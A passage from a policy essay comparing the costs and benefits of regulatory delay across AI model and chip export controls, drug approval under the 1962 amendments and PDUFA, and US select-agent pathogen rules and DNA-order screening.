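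Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to hold a capability back for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online commerce. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a similar expansion under CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control system. CoCom's list of controlled goods grew, which made enforcement harder and encouraged supplier countries to defect.

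Resilience is hard to achieve, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has been bad at all three. A restriction may need only an order from the president. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting models diverts attention and money from better defences. In the year that Washington tightened access to Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut shows that officials can restrict a model without preparing for its spread, but not that the restriction caused the lack of preparation. The Stimson Center still accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

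These critics are therefore closer to Toner than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. All of them would accept a few months' delay if defenders used the time. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments would stop there. They also acknowledge that their advice depends on what AI becomes. If future systems are superintelligent, they write, limiting them to a few organisations might be necessary, and some measures they favour, such as open releases, could make those systems harder to control.

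### Licensing and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, objects to licensing even if it works. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than they can make a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a narrow, supervised service, while the company's staff keep the full model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

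Everyone who wants power then has a reason to seek access to leading AI models. Some will steal the weights, and others will spend about $100 million, the cost of a leading model in 2023, to build their own. The rest will seek jobs at the licensed companies or on the board that grants the licences. Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world, and the companies it regulates would try hard to capture it.

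Howard argues that if AI progress stalls, licensing is an unnecessary nuisance and perhaps a gift to a few large firms. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing gives that technology to a small group, so it does the most damage in the situation its supporters designed it for. He would instead regulate risky uses, hold people liable for the harm they do, and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

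Training costs already limit frontier development to a few organisations, so licensing would add to existing concentration. Ordinary compliance friction is much milder than the licensing board Howard describes, but it still tends to concentrate development because its fixed costs favour large companies. His argument is weakest on misuse. He expects most people to use powerful models to create and protect, which is probably true, but a single group misusing them could be enough to cause a pandemic.

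Howard applied the argument to Anthropic in June 2026, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. He doesn't want to slow AI down, but he wrote that a leading laboratory that does should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. His proposal would shrink the leader's advantage but spread the capability faster, so it would suit someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse.

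### When a leaky control still works

The usual reply to the infeasibility argument is that a control can work without stopping everyone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls on China, makes this case for chips, writing that the aim "is not a perfect seal." According to FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at high markups and without warranties. Training a large model takes thousands of matching chips running for weeks, so a laboratory that relies on smuggled chips trains more slowly and at greater cost. Lenders and partners also stay away for fear of prosecution.

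This reply holds only if the harmful activity depends on quantity. A chip control that lets through a tenth of the chips a laboratory wants still keeps the rest from it. But if a control on model weights lets through one copy, the thief has the whole model and can make more copies. The reply therefore applies much better to slowing a national AI industry than to keeping a finished model from criminals.

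The goods also have to be hard to move. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* contrasts chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number and difficult to install and maintain, with chips, which factories make by the million and smugglers can easily hide. Controls on the machines seem to have done more than controls on the chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* cites congressional testimony by the US commerce secretary that Huawei was expected to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, China legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

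For the controls to work, smuggling has to stay small compared with what buyers would otherwise have bought. A black market shows only that buyers want more chips than they can get lawfully, though FDD treats it as proof that the controls hurt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, a share that is hard to explain by small, irregular batches. The controls may still have kept out far more chips than smugglers brought in, but nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

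Finally, buyers must have no good substitute, and most of them must continue to find the lawful route more attractive than the unlawful one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether American chips can remain a chokepoint permanently. A temporary chokepoint could still be useful, provided someone has a plan for using the time.

### Strict review without the wait

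Other critics support controls but want faster decisions. CSIS, whose survey found exporters waiting far longer than the 38-day average that BIS reported for 2023, calls rigorous review of sensitive technology "deeply necessary for national security". To shorten the wait, CSIS recommends that an oversight body check whether BIS meets its legal deadlines, using a live dashboard or a quarterly report showing how long applications have waited but not their contents. BIS would hire more licensing officers who understand semiconductors and let career staff decide routine cases so that senior officials could concentrate on difficult ones. Applicants would get automatic status updates. If BIS were holding all applications for China until it settled a policy, it would tell applicants and estimate how long that might take.

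The time an application spends unread protects nobody, as Zvi argues. The delay also gives an advantage to firms with connections. Several firms in the survey had hired lawyers who knew BIS officials personally, just to find out where their applications stood, and small firms are less able to do that. Chatham House makes a related complaint that American chip policy as a whole has shifted so often that suppliers struggle to plan.

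An official who runs out of time under a deadline may approve a sale without understanding it, or refuse it to be safe. The CSIS proposal therefore needs the extra staff as much as the deadlines, and a government that enforced only the deadlines could make worse decisions.

Supporters of DNA screening have reached a similar position. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, has four goals for 2030, which Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out:

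- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it screen both orders and customers.
- An attacker can't easily find out which providers might let a dangerous order through.
- Genetic material stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.
- 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Low friction is therefore a measure of success, along with strictness. Lawful customers should be able to predict how long an order will take, without attackers being able to work out who will catch theirs.

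A slow review, however, gives defenders time even when an impostor eventually passes, whereas the protection from a one-week review depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the check. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy may not last. Researchers can now assemble genomes from short DNA fragments that screening may miss, and AI agents may help people evade current protocols. Monrad and colleagues are working on better screening, but say they would change their plans if screening became much less reliable.

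### Why waiting destroys value and a fee moves it

Even a fast system has to impose some burden, and economists have studied which kinds do the least harm. *Screening with Tolls and Damages* (Tokarski, 2025) divides burdens into two types. A toll, such as a fee, queue or form, burdens all applicants equally, however much they want the thing. A damage, such as a delay or a limit on quality or use, reduces the value of the thing, so the keenest applicants lose the most. Nvidia's weakened H20 chip would count as a damaged good.

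In Tokarski's model, an applicant who values a good at a receives

x × a − c

where x is the good's quality, between 0 and 1, and c is the toll. In the earlier inequality for a licence applicant, (1 − d)^T does the work of x, because each month of waiting removes part of the value, and the compliance cost C does the work of c.

Suppose three buyers value an order of chips at $100 million, $50 million and $20 million, and only two orders are available. Each could instead immediately buy a weaker chip worth $10 million to them. To keep the third buyer out, a regulator has to make the better chips worth no more than $10 million to that buyer. A $10 million fee, paperwork costing $10 million, or a delay long enough to halve the order's value would each be enough. If the order loses 3% of its value a month, the delay would have to be about 23 months.

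| Burden (amounts in $ million) | Kept by buyer who values it at 100 | Kept by buyer who values it at 50 | Received by government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 10 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 150 |
| Paperwork costing 10 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 130 |
| Delay that halves the value | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The same two buyers get the chips in every row, and the third takes the weaker ones. The fee moves $20 million to the government, which can spend it, while paperwork uses up the same amount and nobody receives it. The delay destroys $75 million in value, most of it lost by the buyer with the best use for the chips. Tokarski proves more generally that, when there is one scarce good and everyone values the alternative equally, any scheme that relies on damages can be replaced by one that uses only tolls and leaves no applicant worse off. With two scarce goods the result can fail, especially if the people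 who value one highly also value the other highly.

Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, study systems that allocate goods by making people waste resources instead of paying someone. They show that in auctions of several identical items, even the best such system can lose much of the value that ordinary payments would preserve, although the worst-case loss grows only logarithmically.

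AI gives fees another advantage over forms. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models applicants whose skill at manipulation makes qualifying easier without making them better suited to what they are applying for. AI can give many more applicants that skill, but it can't reduce the fee they have to pay.

Tokarski's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator wants buyers to keep as much value as possible. A government trying to slow a rival's military laboratory wants the reverse, and would regard the keenest buyer's $50 million loss as a success. The economics favours fees when a rule exists to ration something or to sort applicants, but gives little reason to avoid delay when delay is the aim.

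Fees also deter rich buyers least. Tokarski (2024), in *Equitable screening*, gives the example of selling early access to a vaccine, where a healthy rich person may outbid a poor person who is seriously ill. Waiting has the opposite bias if richer people value their time more. He finds that, except in special cases, neither method alone can sort people while treating the equally deserving alike, but a menu that combines them can. Applicants could choose between a higher fee with a shorter wait and a lower fee with a longer one.

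Such a menu would work better for sharing scarce computing power among researchers than for security. A state-backed laboratory could easily pay a fee that stopped a university group, and it would buy the shortest wait. If the worrying buyers are rich and in a hurry, delay hurts them more than a fee does, but a fee hurts them more if they are poor and patient, as some criminals are.

The H200 policy is a poor test of charging buyers a fee instead of making them wait, because they face both a wait and a 25% duty. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the duty as in effect an export fee, and CSIS's *Export Controls* criticises it as one of several uses of controls for purposes other than national security. A government that collects a quarter of each sale has a financial reason to approve it. A flat fee that paid for reviewers, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA, would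 create less of a conflict of interest, but a statute currently bars BIS from charging for licences.

### The points in dispute

Supporters and critics of friction disagree about six things that evidence could help to settle.

- They disagree about how much delay friction yields. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months, while FDD thinks controls can hold back a whole national industry. The answer may differ between a finished capability and the chips needed to build the next one.
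- The burden may fall on dangerous users or mainly on honest and small ones. Supporters of friction need attackers to lose more time than defenders do. CSIS and Sentinel Bio think a well-run check can spare most lawful customers.
- Activity may stop, or it may move to foreign suppliers, smugglers or open-weight models. If most of it moves, the control has little effect on the risk and the lawful seller still loses the business.
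- Checks may or may not find cheats. The case for quick review depends on this more than any other.
- A delay may not survive copying. Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard all stress how easily model weights spread, and a single leak could end a delay that officials had planned to last a year.
- Somebody has to control the delay. Howard fears a licensing board that answers to large companies, and CSIS wants public deadlines that outsiders can enforce. Toner's argument needs someone who will end the restriction once defenders are ready, even if keeping it would be easier.

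## Medicines: how approval time changes when and where a product arrives

Medicines are the best-measured case of review time delaying products. For decades, regulators have recorded when companies applied to sell a new drug and when they got approval. The US Congress also made approval much more demanding in 1962 and funded faster reviews in 1992, so economists could study changes in both directions.

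### The 1962 efficacy rule and the drug lag

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected on safety grounds within 60 days, or 180 at most. In 1961 and 1962, reports emerged that European women who had taken the drug thalidomide had given birth to babies with deformities. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe and allowed the FDA to halt or change their clinical trials. The amendments also removed the time limit, so a company could no longer win approval by default.

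New drugs then became much scarcer. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of this drop the law had caused. His model assumes that companies want a certain number of compounds on the market and that each year they close part of the gap:

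new drugs this year = k × (compounds wanted − compounds already introduced)

Peltzman estimated the number of new drugs wanted from prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Data for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about 0.67, meaning that companies closed two-thirds of the gap each year. He then put the later sales figures into the same equation to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. The result was 41 a year, compared with the 16 that did appear, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. A comparison with Britain supported his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

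Losing new drugs does little harm if they would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling poor drugs with exaggerated claims before 1962, doctors would have learned from experience, and demand for those drugs would have fallen faster than demand for drugs approved under the new law. He concluded from such comparisons that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. That calculation left out drug safety, the concern that had led to the law.

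The main weakness of Peltzman's method is that he attributes everything his model fails to predict to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that he modelled the demand for new drugs but not the difficulty of finding them. Researchers in the 1950s may have already made the easier discoveries. Advances in toxicology might have led companies to do more expensive tests whatever the law required. Thalidomide also frightened companies and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this would have cut the number of adventurous drugs even if the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing". The number of new drugs was also volatile, falling from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation tracks that fall well, but he had fitted it to those years.

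The FDA at first replied that the number of important new drugs had not declined, but sales figures make this hard to believe. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 accounted for 5.5%. Peltzman also gathered ratings from hospitals and other expert groups, which suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective either before or after 1962.

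Grabowski and colleagues proposed using Britain as a control. Any worldwide shortage of discoveries would have affected British companies too, and thalidomide had reached British patients directly, but Britain required no formal proof of efficacy until 1971. New drug introductions also fell there during the 1960s, which an FDA commissioner took as evidence that research was yielding less everywhere. But much of the British decline was in drugs discovered in the United States, so the American law may have reduced Britain's supply too. An earlier model by the economist Martin Baily allowed for a shortage of discoveries and still implied that the law had more than tripled the research spending needed for each new drug. When Grabowski and colleagues extended Baily's data by five years, the shortage effect was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of regulation remained. The law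 probably caused much of the decline, but Peltzman's claim that it caused all of it is too strong.

The amendments also changed where drugs appeared first. American companies had usually launched their discoveries at home before selling them abroad. After 1962, a growing share reached Britain first or reached only Britain, according to Grabowski and colleagues. Americans called the resulting wait the drug lag. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites a study which found that between 1977 and 1987, Britain got new drugs on average 27.7 months before the United States, and respiratory drugs 5.1 years before. Congress first responded in 1984 by letting companies extend their patents by up to five years to make up for time lost in review, but this didn't help patients who were waiting.

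The burden was also uneven. Grabowski and Vernon show in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as costs and risks rose. These companies can absorb fixed costs more easily, and they can earn money in one country while they wait for approval in another.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provides a test of the opposite change, because it was meant to speed up approval. Companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that looked like a real advance) within six. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, so the FDA risked losing the fees if it missed its targets.

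Approval times were already falling before 1992, so a simple comparison of before and after would give the law too much credit. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, used 662 approved drugs to separate the two effects. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(approval time) = a + b₁ × (years since 1979) + b₂ × (years since 1992, for drugs filed in 1992–97) + b₃ × (years since 1992, for drugs filed in 1997–2002) + other factors

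The other factors include the type of disease and whether the drug had priority status, which cut approval time to 61% of the standard. Approval time was already falling by 1.7% a year (b₁). The law reduced it by a further 7.6% a year in its first five years (b₂) and 3.6% a year for drugs filed in the next five (b₃). To estimate approval times without the law, Berndt and colleagues set b₂ and b₃ to zero and kept the existing trend. For a drug filed in the law's tenth year, the b₃ term multiplies the expected time by e^(−0.036 × 10), or about 0.70, reducing it from 20.4 months to 14.2.

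| Year | Months to approval without the law | Months to approval with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1997 | 22.3 | 14.9 |
| 2002 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Approval times fell by about ten months, and the law accounts for 62% of that. Most of the reduction came in the first five years.

These are the equation's estimates for a typical drug. The raw averages were higher but fell in a similar way, from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 16.1 under the law's second five-year term. The split between law and trend assumes that the old trend would have continued, and it is sensitive to what else goes into the equation. When Berndt and colleagues added a measure of how long the FDA had been without a confirmed head, the old trend reversed and the estimated effect of the law grew, though they considered those results fragile. Their data also stop in May 2004 and omit recent applications still waiting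 then, which makes approval in the last few years covered look somewhat faster than it was.

The FDA had promised only a decision by the deadline, and a letter listing a drug's deficiencies counted as one. The company then had to fix the deficiencies and resubmit. In the law's first five years the agency generally met its targets, yet only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved within 12 months. An export licensing office can likewise meet a deadline by returning applications without action.

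The period before the application, when companies run their trials, typically lasts two to four times as long as the FDA's review. The law shortened the review, but Berndt and colleagues found that it had no appreciable effect on the earlier period.

The FDA's expansion also approximates the staffing test for accidental delay described earlier. Employment at its drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2002 fees covered 47% of the cost of processing applications. Since approval times fell so far while the legal standard of proof stayed broadly the same, much of the earlier wait was probably accidental. However, the law introduced deadlines as well as fees, so the faster approvals may not be due to staffing alone.

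### Lives gained and hurried approvals

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), the same four economists tried to measure whether the extra speed was worth any loss of safety. They estimated how much earlier each drug had reached the market and used sales data to value the extra time. They put the total benefit to companies and patients at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they describe as equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound on the harm was 56,000 years of life lost.

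Neither figure is a count of patients saved or killed. Philipson and colleagues converted dollars into years of life by valuing each year at $100,000 to $300,000. Dividing $18 billion and $31 billion by $100,000 produces the published range. At $300,000, the gain would be about 60,000 to 103,000 years, and the lower end would barely exceed the upper bound on harm.

That upper bound is pessimistic in attributing to the law every withdrawal of a new drug approved after 1992, and in assuming that those drugs helped nobody. About 2–3% of approved drugs were withdrawn both before and after the law, with no statistically significant difference. But the bound leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, such as side effects that a longer review might have revealed. The law probably did more good than harm, but the margin is less certain than the headline numbers suggest.

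Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review, if it had not already done so. Before the user-fee law, that chance was about the same in months 11 and 12 as in months 13 and 14. Under the law, approvals bunched just before the deadline. After 1997, when the target for standard drugs moved to ten months, the chance of approval in the two months before the deadline was twelve times the chance in the month after it. The targets encouraged this because a drug that missed the deadline could no longer count towards the 90%, so officials had less reason to hurry it.

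Carpenter and colleagues then examined safety warnings, withdrawals, label changes and discontinued products after the drugs were approved. Drugs approved just before a deadline had substantially different records from those approved after it or very early in the review. The comparison controls for the company and the disease each drug treats, but it doesn't prove that haste caused the difference, because officials may have had reasons to finish some kinds of drug in time and let others run over. A licensing office that adopted hard deadlines would have good reason to check its last-minute approvals.

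More recent evidence also suggests that delay can be harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* examines easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 and the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. It finds that more generic competitors entered and prices fell, and that the benefit to consumers outweighed the weaker incentives to innovate. It also finds that the faster vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is an extreme case, though, because delaying a vaccine by a month during one does far more harm than delaying a tenth blood pressure drug.

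### Where companies launch first

Faster review should have brought some drug launches back to the United States if slow review had pushed them abroad. The number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Europe was also trying to speed up its approvals during this time.

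Olson tested the connection between review time and where drugs launch first, using 318 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Of those submitted before the user-fee law, 27% launched first in the United States. The share rose to 40% for drugs submitted in the law's first five years and 58% for later submissions. After adjusting for the type of drug and the company's nationality, Olson found that each month cut from a review raised the chance of a first launch in the United States by about one percentage point. The average review time fell from 31 months to about 17, which would have raised that chance by 14 points.

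Olson found a larger effect from other changes under the law, which raised the predicted chance from 20% to 51% over the first five years. She suggests that higher approval rates and shorter trials were among the causes. The share of applications that succeeded rose from 66% to 80%, and a higher chance of approval makes an application more attractive even if the wait stays the same. Shorter trials are a less convincing explanation, because Berndt and colleagues found that the law had little effect on trial length. Olson measures these other changes by counting the years since the law began, so her estimate may also capture the effects of unrelated developments in the 1990s that her general time trend misses. Her sample leaves out drugs submitted by 2001 but approved later, which could exaggerate the effect in the final years.

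Most countries get a new drug only after it is on sale elsewhere, often many years later. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug with peak sales of more than $1 billion a year in the United States, reached Egypt twelve years after its American approval. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, followed 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Ten years after a drug's first sale anywhere, companies had made only 41% of the possible launches, counting each drug in each country as one. A quarter of new drugs reached the average high-income country within two years and the average low-income country within nine.

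Their explanation resembles the earlier inequality for a licence applicant. A company launches a drug in a country when the profit it expects there exceeds the cost of entering, which includes local trials, regulatory approval, distribution and persuading insurers to cover the drug. Outside close blocs such as the European Union, few countries accept each other's approvals, so the company pays much of that cost again in each new country. A modest fixed cost may not matter in Germany but can keep a drug out of a small, poor country altogether.

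Price rules and patents had the largest policy effects that Cockburn and colleagues measured. Strong price controls reduced the chance of a launch at any given time by 15%. That chance also declines as a drug ages, so the predicted launch lag grew by more, about 25%. The estimated increase in the lag rises above 80% with a method meant to allow for the possibility that countries with slow launches choose different policies. Moving from no drug patents to long ones shortened the lag by about 55%. Both policies change the profit a company can expect rather than its paperwork, and a government could have either with a fast regulator or a slow one. Cockburn and colleagues could not separate the time a company took to apply from the time the regulator took to decide, because historical approval records were too patchy.

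Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues make that division in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA* for 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018, and follow the drugs until the end of 2022. They measure the delay before applying from a company's first application to any of the five regulators.

| Regulator | Share of the drugs it reviewed | Median delay before applying (months) | Median review time (months) |
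|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 |

Australia's regulator took only two months longer than the FDA to review drugs, but companies waited a year and a half before applying for approval there. A faster review would therefore do little to bring new medicines to Australia sooner. Japan had the fastest reviews but still received fewer than half of the drugs.

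Companies tended to apply earlier when the market was larger or the launch price was higher. They also applied about six months earlier for drugs with moderate or high medical value than for those with little. This may be because all the regions except the United States have public bodies that assess how much benefit a new drug adds before deciding what to pay. A company may also hold a drug back from a low-price country because other governments would use that price in their own negotiations.

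Papanicolas and colleagues report associations and do not claim causation. Application dates were missing for nearly half of the drugs approved in Australia, although filling the gaps with estimates hardly changed the results. Regulation can also contribute to the delay before applying, since a company that needs local data or a new set of documents may apply later. Because all five regulators now take roughly similar times, the comparison can't show what would happen if one of them returned to the 31-month reviews of the early 1990s, when Olson's results suggest that slow review did affect where companies launched.

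### Review as a source of information

Drug approval delays products, but it also makes companies produce evidence that might not otherwise exist. A 1977 article hosted by the Cato Institute explains why a market supplies too little of this evidence. Doctors choose the drug but neither pay for it nor take it, and they learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments. So they rely on the manufacturer for information, and it has less reason to be accurate when nobody can check its claims. A required trial gives every doctor the same evidence, including evidence about drugs that fail.

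Waiting can also produce information without a new trial, if another country approves the drug first. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, and evidence of the harm then came from Europe. Olson notes that American regulators may have benefited from foreign experience throughout the years of the drug lag. In an earlier study, she found that drugs sold abroad for less time before reaching the United States had more reports of adverse reactions after approval. But a country can only learn this way if patients elsewhere take the risk first, and if every country waited, none could learn from the others.

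Delay can be worthwhile when it produces information that could change the approval decision, either from a trial or from watching how a drug performs elsewhere. Before 1992, many applications also sat in a backlog, which produced no such information. The user-fee law mostly reduced the time applications spent at the FDA and did not shorten trials, which may be why it saved so many months without a detectable rise in drug withdrawals.

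### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug regulators can impose long delays partly because a company needs permission in each market. Lovastatin's approval in the United States did not make it available in Egypt. Chip exports are similar, since each licence covers particular buyers, and a provider of hosted AI can open its service one country at a time. But a single release of an open-weight model reaches every country, so the twelve-year launch lag for a drug does not indicate how long a country could keep out a published model.

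Drug companies also find it hard to sell without the regulator's approval. They have valuable patents, known factories and a reputation to protect, and they depend on doctors, pharmacies and insurers who mostly handle approved products. When American approval became slow, companies launched in Britain, but they still needed the FDA's permission to sell in the United States. Nvidia is in much the same position, so the medical evidence is a better guide to how rules delay lawful sellers like it than to how they delay smugglers or anonymous developers who are determined to evade them.

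Delaying an AI model also benefits different people than delaying a drug does. A drug mainly helps or harms the patient who takes it, which is why Peltzman and Philipson could use patients' demand to measure what they lost from a delay. The worst harm from a dangerous AI capability falls on people other than the user, so the same method would not work. A delay that would be wasteful for a cancer drug could be worthwhile for a model that helps people build weapons, even if customers wanted both equally.

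Testing an AI model before release, or releasing it in stages, can produce information, as a clinical trial does. But a person planning an attack can behave well during a trial period and wait for wider access, while a drug's side effects do not depend on whether anyone is watching. Officials learn even less about the technology from a licence review for a chip, because they already know what the chip does. They need to learn who the buyer is and where the chip will end up.

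Finally, a delay of the same length matters more in AI than in medicine. The user-fee law shortened approval by about six months for products that may stay useful for decades. American developers lead open-weight models in hacking ability by only about six months, so a review as long as the FDA's could outlast the lead it was meant to protect.

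## Pathogens and DNA orders: who carries the burden

Dangerous pathogens can harm many more people than those who handle them, so governments have a stronger reason to accept delay than they do with most medicines. But some of the scientists who handle these pathogens are developing vaccines and treatments, and rules meant to stop terrorists can easily slow their work.

### The American rules on pathogens

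In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of microbes. No law prevented him from owning them, but the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris lied about having one. He then grew impatient and phoned to ask where the vials were. His description of his planned experiments alarmed the staff, who alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and police found the vials unopened in his car. Morse (2015) recounts the case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the rules Congress adopted in response to the case.

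From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of 42 listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 infections and five deaths. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because a laboratory that kept a pathogen without sending or receiving it did not have to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required these laboratories to register too. They also limited access to people with a legitimate need who gave their fingerprints and passed a government security check. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

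The checks delayed research. According to Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist interviewed in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, she waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter a laboratory of the highest security level. Newcomers later needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Her team also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. Additional Army rules and other countries' laws caused some of this delay.

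In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had used research money for required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the select agent rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey that Morse cites, however, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security check as the most effective part of the rules.

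### Fewer papers for each dollar

The best-known attempt to measure the effect on research is a 2010 study by Dias, Casman and colleagues, which compared publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the 2002 law. They left out review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect. They took funding figures from two databases of federal grants and used lists of co-authors to see which institutions worked together. For comparison, they tracked research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover.

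| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times more expensive. But *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, which no pathogen rule can explain. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

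Even the adjusted figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules, because biodefence budgets surged after 2001. The number of anthrax papers rose while the number per dollar fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level, so funding must have grown more than fivefold. A field that expands this quickly has to train newcomers and equip laboratories, and papers can appear years after the grants that paid for them. *Klebsiella* was not a biodefence priority, so the comparison with it does not correct for the surge in funding.

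Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research being done. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than bench work, and universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Researchers did tell Casman about compliance burdens such as guards, security cameras and having to record the exact volume of a sample each time they moved it between containers, and some said their work took twice as long. The rules probably did make research more expensive, but the fivefold figure is better read as an upper limit on their effect than as an estimate of it.

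The field still grew after 2002. More scientists published on the two pathogens, and new authors joined at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research. Many soon left, though some may have been graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. Research also spread to more institutions, whereas innovation in medicines had become more concentrated after the 1962 drug law. The most likely explanation is that money raised the value of taking part by more than compliance costs rose for licence applicants.

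Casman told Grant that the rules had inhibited work with foreign scientists, but the evidence is mixed. Joint papers by American and foreign authors increased for Ebola and decreased for anthrax, though the decrease was only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Restrictions on possessing the bacteria should have done the most damage to research that needed them, so something else may have caused the decrease. In interviews, researchers said that their partnerships had survived but that sending organisms to each other, especially across borders, had become much slower.

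### Whether the rules stopped an attack

Counting papers can show what happened to lawful research, but not whether the rules prevented an attack. The official incident reports are only slightly more informative. Between 2004 and 2010, registered laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss among 3,412 shipments and concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the package. The lack of reported thefts could mean that security worked or that nobody tried to steal anything. Germany kept relying on its older biosafety laws after 2001, but attacks are too rare for a comparison of the two countries to reveal much.

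The rules also leave open two ways to obtain a pathogen. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory, so the attacker may have had lawful access. Many select agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training could collect them. Critics therefore think the rules help most with pathogens such as smallpox, which no longer circulates.

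At least the rules make it easier to investigate and prosecute. Possessing a listed pathogen without registration is now an offence, whereas prosecutors could convict Harris only of wire fraud. The rules also give the authorities a better list of who has which pathogens.

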